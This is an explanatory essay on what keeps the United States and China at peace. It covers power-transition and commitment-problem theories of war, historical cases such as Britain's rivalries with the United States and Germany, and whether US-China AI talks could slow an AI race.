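# What keeps the United States and China from war, and whether AI talks between them can slow an AI race

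## What is the disagreement about, and what would count as stability?

The great powers are the few states strong enough to put up a serious fight against any other. Wars between them are rare and exceptionally destructive, and since 1945 they have carried the risk that nuclear weapons would be used. The United States and China are the two strongest great powers. They have the two largest economies, both have nuclear weapons, and their armies have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Scholars of international relations disagree about what keeps this kind of peace, and so about what could end it. The disagreement now has practical importance because Washington and Beijing are holding talks on artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which both countries lead and which could change their relative strength.

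### Two explanations of peace

The structural explanation starts from the power structure, which is how military and economic capability is divided among states and how that division is changing. No world government can protect a state or enforce its treaties, a condition scholars call anarchy, so each government has to look after itself and cannot rely on a rival's present good intentions for its safety. Robert Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to the same view. On the structural account, peace holds while neither side expects to gain by fighting. It comes under strain during a power shift, a change in two states' relative strength that also changes what each could win in a war. This is partly because nothing will force the rising state to keep its promises once it is the stronger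 one.

The institutional explanation emphasises restraints that work whatever the balance of power. Trade makes war expensive for people on both sides, and voters, parties and business groups can punish a leader who starts one. Institutions, meaning lasting rules, treaties, organisations and channels, shape what states expect of one another, for example by making cheating easier to notice or giving officials a regular place to settle disputes. People who hold this view usually accept that anarchy is real. Jervis, in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, argued that realists and neoliberals, the two academic camps closest to these explanations, differ over whether the conflict in the world is unnecessary, given that states are looking for security, and over how much institutions matter, but not really over how much conflict there is. Better information and rules could remove some of the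 conflict if a good deal of it is unnecessary, but rules can do much less if most of it comes from interests that really do clash.

The explanations lead to different predictions when their proposed causes change separately. Suppose China's share of world power grows quickly for ten years while trade, domestic politics and institutions stay the same. A structural theorist expects the danger of war to rise, while an institutional theorist expects little change. Their predictions are reversed if the balance of power holds steady while trade collapses, officials stop meeting and politics in both capitals turns hostile. Such clear cases are rare because the proposed causes tend to change together. A country that grows richer usually trades more as well, and a government that fears a rising rival may cut trade for that reason. Many scholars also combine the two views, arguing for instance that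 institutions restrain great powers, but only while the balance of power allows it.

### Three senses of stability

Stability between great powers, in its plainest sense, means a low chance of major war, including a war that grows out of a crisis neither side wanted. Seventy years without a war are good evidence that the chance is low, but a higher chance and some luck could also explain them.

Crisis stability is narrower. It exists when fear of an imminent attack does not pressure either side to strike first in a crisis. James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traced the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out the mechanism in 1960. If one state's missiles can destroy many of the other's on the ground, it may gain a real advantage by striking first. Each side knows that the other has this incentive. So a government that would rather not fight may still come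 to think that waiting is more dangerous, and its rival, guessing this, has a reason to strike even sooner. Schelling argued that when relations are already very bad, for whatever reason, this fear could lead to war. He did not claim that wars usually start this way.

Arms-race stability means that states feel no pressure to build up their arms. Acton defined it for nuclear forces as the absence of any incentive to enlarge or improve them out of fear that an opponent could gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He thought the same fear produced both crisis instability and arms-race instability, but over different lengths of time. Within minutes or days, a frightened state might fire. Within hours or days, it might put its forces on alert, as the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, it might move weapons it already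 has, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike. Over years, it might build new weapons.

A relationship can have one kind of stability without the others. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other throughout the Cold War while building enormous arsenals. Two states with small, unchanging forces parked in the open would have no arms race, but any crisis between them would be very dangerous, since whoever fired first might disarm the other. A build-up can even make a crisis safer if it adds missiles that would survive an attack, because the state that has them has less reason to launch quickly. Acton noted that every nuclear-armed state has missiles on trucks or in submarines, presumably in large part because an enemy has trouble destroying them. War can also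 start without an arms race or pressure to fire first, because a government wants something badly enough to fight for it.

The strategists Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter complained in 1988 that the Cold War theory of stability treated misplaced fear of attack as the main reason countries attack each other. Acton accepted that the main causes of conflict are political, but answered that advocates of stability had never said otherwise. That seems right, and it limits how much crisis stability can help settle the argument between the two explanations. Crisis stability is worth having because neither side needs to shoot first, but it doesn't resolve the political dispute between them.

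Governments also do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, recounts a memo he wrote for President Kennedy in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Schelling was also writing in favour of mutual restraint at about that time, yet he advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should do so mainly to send a message and raise the risk to Moscow, rather than to destroy targets. The essay attributes this contradiction to Washington's aim of protecting a city deep inside Soviet-controlled territory, because a country that fully accepts its own vulnerability has trouble making threats on behalf of someone else. Any great power that promises to defend places close to its rival will feel some of the same pressure to make risky threats.

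### The security dilemma

Arms build-ups can happen without an aggressor, because the steps one state takes to protect itself often alarm another and make it less safe, so it responds in kind. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Jervis gave the example of a navy. Britain depended on sea trade and needed warships to keep the shipping lanes open, but whatever the British intended, the same warships could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were partly right, but they often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies had long been to the British fleet.

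People can usually protect their homes without frightening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on the windows. Armies and navies have few ways to protect a country that don't frighten other countries.

Jervis explained the difficulty with a story from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone. But if one runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry, so a hunter who doubts his neighbour may run first. In the same way, two states may both prefer mutual disarmament to anything else and still both arm, because the worst outcome for each is to be the only one without weapons. Cooperation is more likely when its rewards are larger, when there is less to gain by cheating, and when each side expects the other to hold back. Jervis stressed how much a state would suffer if it held back and its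 rival did not. A country that could survive the rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States was in that position, while the programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

Scholars disagree about whether the security dilemma varies in strength. Jervis thought it did, and that it eases when defence is easier than attack. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Sebastian Rosato (2026) argues from a structural theory that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If Rosato is right, talks can manage a competition but are unlikely to end it. On Jervis's view, governments could try to ease the dilemma by changing the conditions that affect its strength.

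### Where AI comes in

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies need compute, meaning chips and processing time, to train and run these models. Compute has become a matter of state policy because chips are physical goods that a few firms make and governments can count and withhold. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

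Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a state or company would choose if it did not fear a rival's gains. Speed alone does not prove racing, because a company may hurry to serve paying customers and would hurry just as much if the other country had no AI industry. Showing that a state or company is racing requires knowing what it would have done without that fear, which is hard to observe. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI, either alone or by agreement. Export controls on chips are not pacing in this sense, because they slow the other side's development without restricting one's own.

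The security dilemma applies fairly well to AI. A country that uses a model to find and repair flaws in its own computer networks can use the same model to find flaws in a rival's. The rival sees the capability but has to guess the purpose, much as Germany did with British warships.

AI matters to the older argument about war for two reasons. First, economies and armies normally take decades to overtake one another, but AI might shorten that to years if it greatly accelerates research, production or weapons design, which is uncertain. Second, the two countries that lead in AI are the same two whose peace is in question. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* calls America and China today's technological superpowers. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, said in September 2026 that both are major countries in AI which compete but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls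 for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). A government could treat most earlier technologies with military uses separately from the rivalry, but a decision to slow down AI is also a decision about relative power.

The three senses of stability apply to different parts of the problem. If an AI system accidentally damaged another country's networks, that country's government might mistake the damage for an attack. A hotline that let officials quickly explain the accident would help with crisis stability. It would do very little to slow an AI race, which is closer to a problem of arms-race stability and would require limits that each side could check. Neither measure would settle whether the two states will fight over something else, such as Taiwan.

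### "Strategic stability" as an official phrase

Both governments now use the word "stability" for their relationship. In May 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By September they had added respect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text with the longer wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it first among the outcomes.

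Strategic stability has a different, technical meaning in arms control, where it normally refers to crisis stability and arms-race stability together. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* describes a situation in which neither of two nuclear-armed adversaries has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms. Washington and Moscow used the term in much this way in 1990. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, they promised to seek agreements that would help their forces survive an attack and remove incentives for a first strike.

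The new phrase covers far more but commits the two sides to less. In Xinhua's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. summit and common understandings* (2026), the Chinese foreign minister described four kinds of stability. These were positive stability, with cooperation as the mainstay; healthy stability, with competition within proper limits; constant stability, with manageable differences; and lasting stability, with peace that both countries can expect to continue. He also said that each side must respect the other's core interests. Kelsey Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, judged that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May meeting and concluded that the Americans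 meant managed trade, while the Chinese meant rules of conduct for the whole relationship, with Taiwan at the centre. The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet.

China favors the term, although Acton reported in 2013 that much Chinese writing doubted whether the classic concept could apply to the two countries, since it seemed to require a balance that did not exist between them. After its eight numbered outcomes, Xinhua's September list adds a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. This is the item on the list closest to crisis stability.

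Officials draw on both explanations of peace, sometimes in the same speech. Wang reported that Xi had asked whether the two countries could overcome the Thucydides Trap, the structural theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. He also made the trade argument that neither country could prosper without the other. The White House called the new boards on trade and investment "two new institutions". These statements don't show which explanation is correct.

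Judging what AI talks can do requires first asking how a power shift could cause a war that neither side wants, whether that has happened often enough to worry about, and whether China is still overtaking the United States. If there is a danger, the next questions are whether trade and domestic politics hold it in check, and whether institutions add anything of their own or merely reflect what the strong already want. Only then does it make sense to ask whether AI shifts power fast enough to make the two states race, what their talks have produced, and when talks and limits have slowed rivals before. An agreement would also need some way for each side to check on the other, and it would have to survive the problem the structural school warns about, that one side may later be strong enough to do without it.

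## How can a shift in power cause a war that neither side wants?

Structural theorists agree that changes in relative strength are dangerous, but they disagree about which changes matter, which state is likely to start the fighting, and whether evenly matched rivals are safer than unequal ones. Even the winner of a war loses lives and wealth, so a shift in power ought to produce a new bargain. A theory of war has to explain why it sometimes produces fighting instead, and many of these theorists' arguments don't.

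### Five structural theories

Kenneth Waltz gave the structural explanation its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed little about what states want beyond survival. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, draws on him when it describes states as seeking security at a minimum. States facing a stronger one will arm or look for allies, so power tends to balance. Waltz thought balancing worked best under bipolarity, when there are two great powers, because each knows its main rival and can answer a threat by its own efforts. With several great powers, a government can misjudge who will fight beside whom, or leave a danger for others to deal with. He accepted that two powers watching each other closely would overreact to small events, but he thought miscalculation among several was worse.

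John Mearsheimer starts from similar premises in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) and reaches a darker conclusion, which he calls offensive realism. He argues that because governments cannot be sure of a rival's intentions, they are safest when they are much stronger than their neighbors. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain at a rival's expense when the likely losses are acceptable. Each would like to dominate its own region and keep other states from dominating theirs. Like Waltz, Mearsheimer prefers bipolarity. He most fears a system of several great powers in which one is strong enough to try to control the region.

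A. F. K. Organski had already rejected the idea that balance keeps the peace. His *World Politics* (1958) set out power transition theory, which describes a hierarchy led by a dominant state that made most of the rules and has satisfied allies below it. While the dominant state is far ahead, challengers cannot win and it has no need to fight them. The danger comes when a large, dissatisfied country industrialises and approaches equality. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Power Transition Theory* says that, under the theory, the weaker of the two is the more likely aggressor. It also describes an extension by Douglas Lemke, who argued that each region has its own smaller hierarchy within the global one.

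The theory depends heavily on the word "dissatisfied". The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, and supporters of the theory say this is because Americans were broadly content with the order Britain had built. That may be right, but it is hard to check. Researchers have treated alliances and arms build-ups as signs of dissatisfaction, but a country that expects a war for any other reason would show the same signs. If the best evidence that a state was dissatisfied is that it later attacked, its dissatisfaction cannot be used to predict the attack.

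Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a dominant state sets up an international order that suits it. Other economies then grow faster, until the division of territory, influence and rules no longer matches the balance of power. The dominant state can respond by finding more resources, cutting back its commitments or attacking before the challenger grows too strong. Gilpin thought that a hegemonic war, a war over who runs the system, had usually resolved this mismatch, and that either side might start one.

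Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) nearly reverses Organski's argument. Copeland argued that a rising state has good reason to wait, because it will be stronger later, while a militarily dominant state has a motive to fight now if it expects a deep decline that it cannot stop. If there are only two great powers, such a state may fight even when it is only as strong as its rival. If there are several, it needs a large lead over each of them, because it may have to fight more than one.

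### Does parity bring peace or war?

These theories disagree about whether an equal balance of power makes war less likely. The balance-of-power school holds that it does, because neither side can be confident of winning. The preponderance school, which includes Organski, holds that a wide gap is safer because the weaker side does not dare to fight and the stronger side has no need to. Robert Powell reported in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) that statistical tests had found support for each view.

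Both arguments are incomplete, because equal states may each think they can win, and a much stronger state may keep asking for more. In a later article, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than it gets from the status quo. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of whatever two states are disputing. A state with an even chance of winning what is left can expect 40 per cent of the original value from a war. It is satisfied if it already holds half and dissatisfied if it holds only a fifth. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect 64 per cent, so it too may be satisfied or dissatisfied, depending on what it has now.

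On this definition, the danger comes from a gap between a state's strength and its share of the benefits, not from parity or preponderance itself. Gilpin's view is similar. A power shift can open such a gap because it changes the odds of winning a war while borders, alliances and rules stay the same. The definition also gives "dissatisfied" a meaning that doesn't depend on whether a war followed, although outsiders still can't see how likely a government privately thinks it is to win.

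The theories also disagree about who would start a war. If China is still gaining on the United States, an analyst who follows Organski would look for signs that China was preparing to attack, while one who follows Copeland would look for signs that the United States was.

### Why don't the two sides make a deal?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) objected that none of the standard structural arguments explains why states fight when a settlement would do them less harm. Waltz, for example, had argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon agreed that nothing does, but pointed out that this gives nobody a reason to choose something so destructive.

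Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. One would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. War is then worth 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker one. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. A state dissatisfied with the status quo should be able to get concessions, because the other side would rather concede than fight.

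Fearon found two main reasons why sensible governments might still fail to agree. The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own forces and resolve than its rival does, and it has an incentive to exaggerate them to get better terms. Talking doesn't necessarily help, because a government that would give way has as much reason to sound tough as one that would fight. When Fearon added messages that carried no penalty for bluffing to a simple model of bargaining under uncertainty, the risk of war stayed the same.

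The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. This can happen even if the two governments agree on who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims. It causes preventive wars, which a declining state starts to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

### The commitment problem, step by step

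In Fearon's model, the prize is worth 1 in every period, which might be a year. The declining state would win a war with probability p if it fought now. If it waits one period, its chance falls to p − Δ and stays there. War costs it c per period, and whoever wins keeps the prize permanently. Both states value the future a little less than the present, by a discount factor d. With d = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

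If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c in every period. The value of that whole stream today is

(p − c) / (1 − d).

If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it in the present period is the entire prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state is stronger and has no reason to be so generous. It will offer just enough to make fighting unattractive, which is p − Δ − c per period. So peace is worth at most

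1 + d(p − Δ − c) / (1 − d).

The declining state does better by fighting when the value of war is larger than the value of peace. Rearranging the terms gives the condition

dΔ > (1 − d)(1 − p + c).

The left side reflects what the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side reflects what it gains by taking the whole prize for one period instead of going to war. Fearon's version treats the cost of war as a single sum and uses the rising state's chances of winning, but the condition is the same.

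If d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.9 gives a threshold of about 0.056. The declining state therefore prefers to fight now if waiting a year would cut its chance of winning by more than about 5.6 percentage points. If it would lose 10 points, war is worth 5 to it and peace at most 4.6.

Neither side wants this war, because both would be better off with a permanent division that gave the declining state 60 percent and the rising state 40 percent. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period, then war is worth 5 to the declining state and 3 to the rising one, out of a total of 10. The division would be worth 6 and 4. The rising state would promise that division to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But both governments know that it could demand more next year and that the declining state would have to agree.

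In Fearon's model, the declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not fear a later attack, as it does in the usual account of preventive war. The uncertainty about intentions that Mearsheimer describes may make matters worse, but the model produces a war without it. Fearon also noted that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to fight now.

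Fearon used Germany and Russia in 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and the Austrians feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder whatever its motives, and Austria would have had to accept it. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon thought the fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk war. He did not claim that this fear alone caused the war.

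In the model, a stronger declining state will fight over a smaller shift in power, because having the whole prize for a year is hardly better than what it could win in a war. With the same costs and discount factor, the threshold is about 0.022 for a declining state that would win nine wars in ten and about 0.089 for one that would win three in ten. This fits Copeland better than Organski in the dispute over parity, since it means that a shift can be dangerous long before the rising state draws level.

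### When no shift is large enough

The formula holds only while p − Δ − c is not negative. If it is negative, the declining state would rather give up the whole prize than fight over it later, and since the rising state cannot take more than everything, a still larger shift makes no difference. If c is greater than p, war is worth less than nothing to the declining state even today, and no shift can make it worthwhile. In the worked example, the limit on c is lower. Once c reaches 0.5, one year of the whole prize is worth at least as much to the declining state as a war, however badly it does afterwards. Nuclear weapons matter so much to the argument because they can raise c for a great-power war past any such limit.

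Short of that limit, the cost of war, c, deters little in this version of the model. Doubling c from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the threshold only from 0.056 to 0.067. The effect is small because a higher cost also weakens the declining state in later bargaining, when the rising state can demand more from a rival that would lose more by fighting.

That result depends on who benefits when the two sides avoid a war. Fearon's rising state makes the demands, so it gets the whole benefit of avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and gets that benefit instead. In the worked example, where each side loses 0.1 by fighting, this change raises the threshold for war from 0.056 to about 0.26. Powell's general condition for a breakdown is that power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would together save by not fighting. On those terms, a loss of 10 points in a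 year would not cause a war. A rising state that wants to avoid being attacked therefore has a reason to let its rival keep more than the minimum, if it can make that generosity last.

### Why speed matters

A declining state compares what it can get now with what it will get next period, so whether it fights depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size. Suppose its chance of winning falls by 30 points. If that happens in one year, the loss is far above the threshold of 5.6 points and the state fights. If the loss is spread evenly over ten years, it is only 3 points a year, which is always below the threshold, because the threshold starts at 5.6 points and rises to almost 9 as the state weakens. Each year the rising state can then concede enough to make peace better than war for the declining state.

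The number 0.056 is an illustration, not a measurement. A more patient declining state, with a discount factor of 0.99, would fight over a yearly loss of about half a percentage point. How slow a shift must be to avoid war also depends on how often the two sides can adjust their bargain, because a "period" in the model is the time between one settlement and the next.

Colin Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, modelled shifts that continue over many periods and found that a relatively slow but persistent one can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. In the worked example, successive losses can together cause war even on the terms that favour the declining state, under which it keeps whatever peace saves. If it loses 20 points once, peace is worth up to 5.5 and war is worth 5, so it stays at peace. If it expects to lose another 20 points the year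 after, peace is worth only about 4.3, even if it receives the whole prize in both of the first two years. It then goes to war, though neither loss alone would be enough to cause one. A loss of 4 points a year for ten years, also 40 points in total, would not cause a war on these terms.

Powell showed that the same logic covers pre-emptive war, the danger in Schelling's account of crisis stability. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the advantage of striking first, so its relative power drops as soon as it decides to wait. In Fearon's model, no division of the prize can prevent war if striking first, rather than second, improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Fearon doubted that leaders often face such a large first-strike advantage. Even the leaders of July 1914, many of whom believed strongly in attacking first, had lived at peace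 with the same weapons for years.

Economic growth is seldom fast enough to change the odds of a war by several points in a year. A new kind of weapon might change them that quickly, and the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the approach of superhuman AI in one country could too.

### Power that states choose and hide

In Fearon's model, power shifts regardless of what governments decide. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large and rapid shifts happen because a government decides to invest in its military. Such a government could also be persuaded or frightened into not investing.

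Debs and Monteiro found that peace holds if the rival can see the investment. The rival can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready, and a government that believes the threat will not start building them. If the rival can't see the investment, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapons once it is too late to stop them. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is building weapons. The United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that its inspectors later failed to find.

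This result implies that secrecy can itself cause war and that inspections can help prevent it. But openness keeps the peace only if a state that is arming believes its rival would attack to stop it. For that threat to be believable, the attack must be likely enough to work, and the attacker's likely losses must be low enough. A state that is too dangerous to attack can arm openly, so the threat is more believable against a country with one unfinished reactor than against a nuclear-armed great power.

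### Can states bargain over power itself?

The strongest objection to this argument is that states can negotiate over power as well as over what they are disputing. If a rising state's growth is likely to provoke an attack, it has a reason to limit that growth or to give the other side some of the sources of its strength. Fearon accepted this and pointed to the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. He read the practice as a way of reducing the other states' motive for preventive war.

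Concessions of this kind can create a commitment problem of their own. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Giving up the islands would have weakened Finland in the next negotiation. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and their refusal led to the Winter War.

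That fear does not always rule out a deal. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory that changes hands makes its new owner a little stronger. If strength grows smoothly with territory, the two states never fight. The weaker one gives up territory in small steps because war would not leave it better off at any step. They may fight if one concession brings a sudden jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river line might. Powell calculated that if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must raise the gaining side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain between very patient states. Small concessions are therefore safer than large ones, provided that the source of power can be divided.

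Agreed limits could also help where neither side is rising. Powell pointed out that most models treat war as expensive and deterrence as free, although armies cost money every year. A state may decide that one war to remove a threat is cheaper than paying to deter it indefinitely. President Eisenhower appears to have considered this choice in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of staying ready for a Soviet nuclear attack. Rivals that can hold down their military spending together weaken this motive for war.

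Fearon said his remedy works only if states can reliably transfer the sources of power. They can transfer a province or a fleet, but knowledge is much harder to transfer because a country that shares what its engineers know still has the engineers.

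## Does the record show that power shifts lead to war, and is China still overtaking?

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler first tested power transition theory on data in *The War Ledger* (1980). They looked for wars big enough to decide who led the international system, with a great power on each side, very heavy losses, and a loser that gave up territory or people. They dropped the Napoleonic Wars for lack of figures, which left four: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They measured power by national output and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's. They divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of roughly two decades and checked every pair of leading contenders in each.

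This gave them 20 cases. In four the two states were unequal, and in six they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. None of these ten cases led to war. In the other ten, one state was overtaking the other, and five of those led to war. Overtaking therefore looked close to necessary for a major war, but not sufficient. If the 20 cases were independent, all five wars would fall in the overtaking group by chance only about once in 60 tries. They are not independent, because a single world war can add several pairs to the table, so the evidence is weaker than that.

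Organski's prediction about timing also failed. He had expected a challenger to attack shortly before it drew level, but in *The War Ledger* the wars came after the overtaking. Later researchers extended the theory to more states and periods. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed two decades of this work using a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who considered a research programme healthy if its revisions predicted new facts rather than only explaining away old failures. They judged the programme healthy overall and praised Lemke's extension to regional hierarchies. But they found it weakest on when transition wars begin, who starts them and what causes them, which a government in Washington or Beijing would most want to know.

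### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known evidence comes from Graham Allison of Harvard, whose "Thucydides's Trap" is named after the Greek historian's claim that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises 16 rivalries from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990. Allison's team identified the rising and ruling powers from leading historical accounts rather than by a single numerical test.

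The political scientist Hanania (2021) thought it unsound to infer from this record that the United States and China have about a 75 per cent chance of war. He thought Allison's definitions were unclear, his method left out other causes of war, and his selection of cases was biased. The set includes the Pacific war of 1941, for example, although the American economy was then several times the size of Japan's and Japan could not displace the United States. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes its researchers as still assembling measures of national power.

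Selection bias may matter most. Historians write much more about rivalries that ended in war than about countries that grew rich without alarming others. If a search turned up eight overlooked cases of that kind, the share ending in war would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. Careful teams can also disagree about which cases belong on the list. Graduate students and faculty at NYU repeated the exercise and found 21 cases, then removed three that they thought were really about royal succession or religion, leaving 18.

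Even with a perfect random sample of 16 cases, the true rate of war could be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. The set also has no comparison group of rivals whose relative strength stayed the same. European great powers fought so often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries that such a pair would probably have gone to war too. Both cases after 1945 ended without war.

Allison does not claim much more than this. He admits in an appendix to his book that the data set may be too small for statistical purposes, as Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*. The Belfer Center's *Applied History* treats the cases as a warning to policymakers and says that history does not supply a script. The cases are reasonable as a warning, but the 75 per cent figure should not be used as a forecast.

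### Britain's two rising rivals

Britain faced two rising powers at about the same time, the United States and Germany, and fought only Germany. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. German output passed Britain's only shortly before the First World War, although Germany made 17.6 million tonnes of steel in 1913 to Britain's 7.7 million. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't explain why Britain fought Germany rather than the United States.

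Britain and the United States came closest to war in 1895, over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded arbitration and claimed that his country was practically sovereign on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. President Cleveland then asked Congress to fund an American commission to draw the border, and said the United States would resist any British attempt to cross it. Weeks later Kaiser Wilhelm II publicly congratulated the Boers on defeating a British raid in southern Africa, which gave the British government a second quarrel to worry about. Britain accepted arbitration, and the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land.

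More concessions followed. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on a tribunal over the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. The Royal Navy then cut its forces in the western Atlantic. Each step was small, and none helped the United States threaten the British Isles. This fits Powell's conclusion that small concessions are safer than large ones.

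Germany's naval buildup threatened Britain's control of the waters around it, which Britain could not give up gradually. The German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began a battle fleet based in the North Sea, a day's sailing from the English coast. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted the fleet to be strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. Britain imported much of its food by sea, so it responded by building more warships than Germany.

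Yet by 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army, and in the summer of 1914 Britain and Germany were close to agreements on the Baghdad railway and Portugal's colonies. The war grew out of a dispute among Austria, Serbia and Russia. German generals feared the Russian rearmament due for completion around 1917, and their plan for a war on two fronts sent the army through Belgium, which brought Britain in. So the power shift that most worried German leaders in July 1914 was probably Russia's rise. Allison's summary, that a rising Germany fought a ruling Britain, is accurate but may misidentify the cause of the war.

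Historians still argue about why the American case ended well. Kori Schake (*Safe Passage*, 2017) emphasised that the British and Americans had come to see each other as alike. Christopher Layne (*Kant or Cant*, 1994) thought Britain backed down in the Venezuelan crisis because it had too many other enemies. Distance and Canada's vulnerability also mattered. We cannot determine how much weight each factor deserves from two cases that differ in at least four ways.

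The comparison is uncomfortable for Washington because Britain kept the peace largely by giving up its position in the rising power's own region. To do the same, the United States would have to leave East Asia to China, including US allies and self-governing Taiwan, which might object.

### Does the pattern hold outside Europe?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Europe or from countries fighting Europeans. David Kang and Xinru Ma objected to this in *Power Transitions* (2018) and developed the argument in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), which covers some 1,500 years of East Asian history. They found that almost every change of regime before the twentieth century began with trouble at home. In 1644, for instance, rebels took Beijing from the Ming dynasty before the Manchus captured the city. The region's largest international war, Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, also fits the theory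 badly, because Japan was much weaker than China and nowhere near overtaking it. Kang and Ma think the region was stable because its states shared an understanding of their relative rank.

The East Asian evidence does show that big differences in power don't always produce fear or balancing alliances, which is a problem for Waltz and Mearsheimer but less of one for Organski. China was so far ahead of its settled neighbours for most of the centuries studied that few pairs ever came near equality, and Organski's theory predicts peace in that situation. Chinese dynasties also repeatedly fought the peoples of the northern steppe. East Asia had too few near-equal rivals for its history to show much about what happens when one overtakes another.

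### Is China still overtaking?

Drezner (2019) observed that international relations scholars treat power as their defining concept but don't agree on what it means. The choice of measure determines whether the United States or China is ahead, and sometimes whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

The American economy is much larger than China's at market exchange rates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in October 2026 that gross domestic product (GDP) this year would be $32.64 trillion in the United States and $21.55 trillion in China, according to Minfin's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026). China's GDP would then be 66 per cent of America's. The ratio rose from about 41 per cent in 2010 to 71 per cent in 2020, then fell to about 64 per cent in 2025. China's share of the world economy peaked at 18.5 per cent in 2021 and fell to 16.6 per cent in 2025, according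 to Statistics Times (2026).

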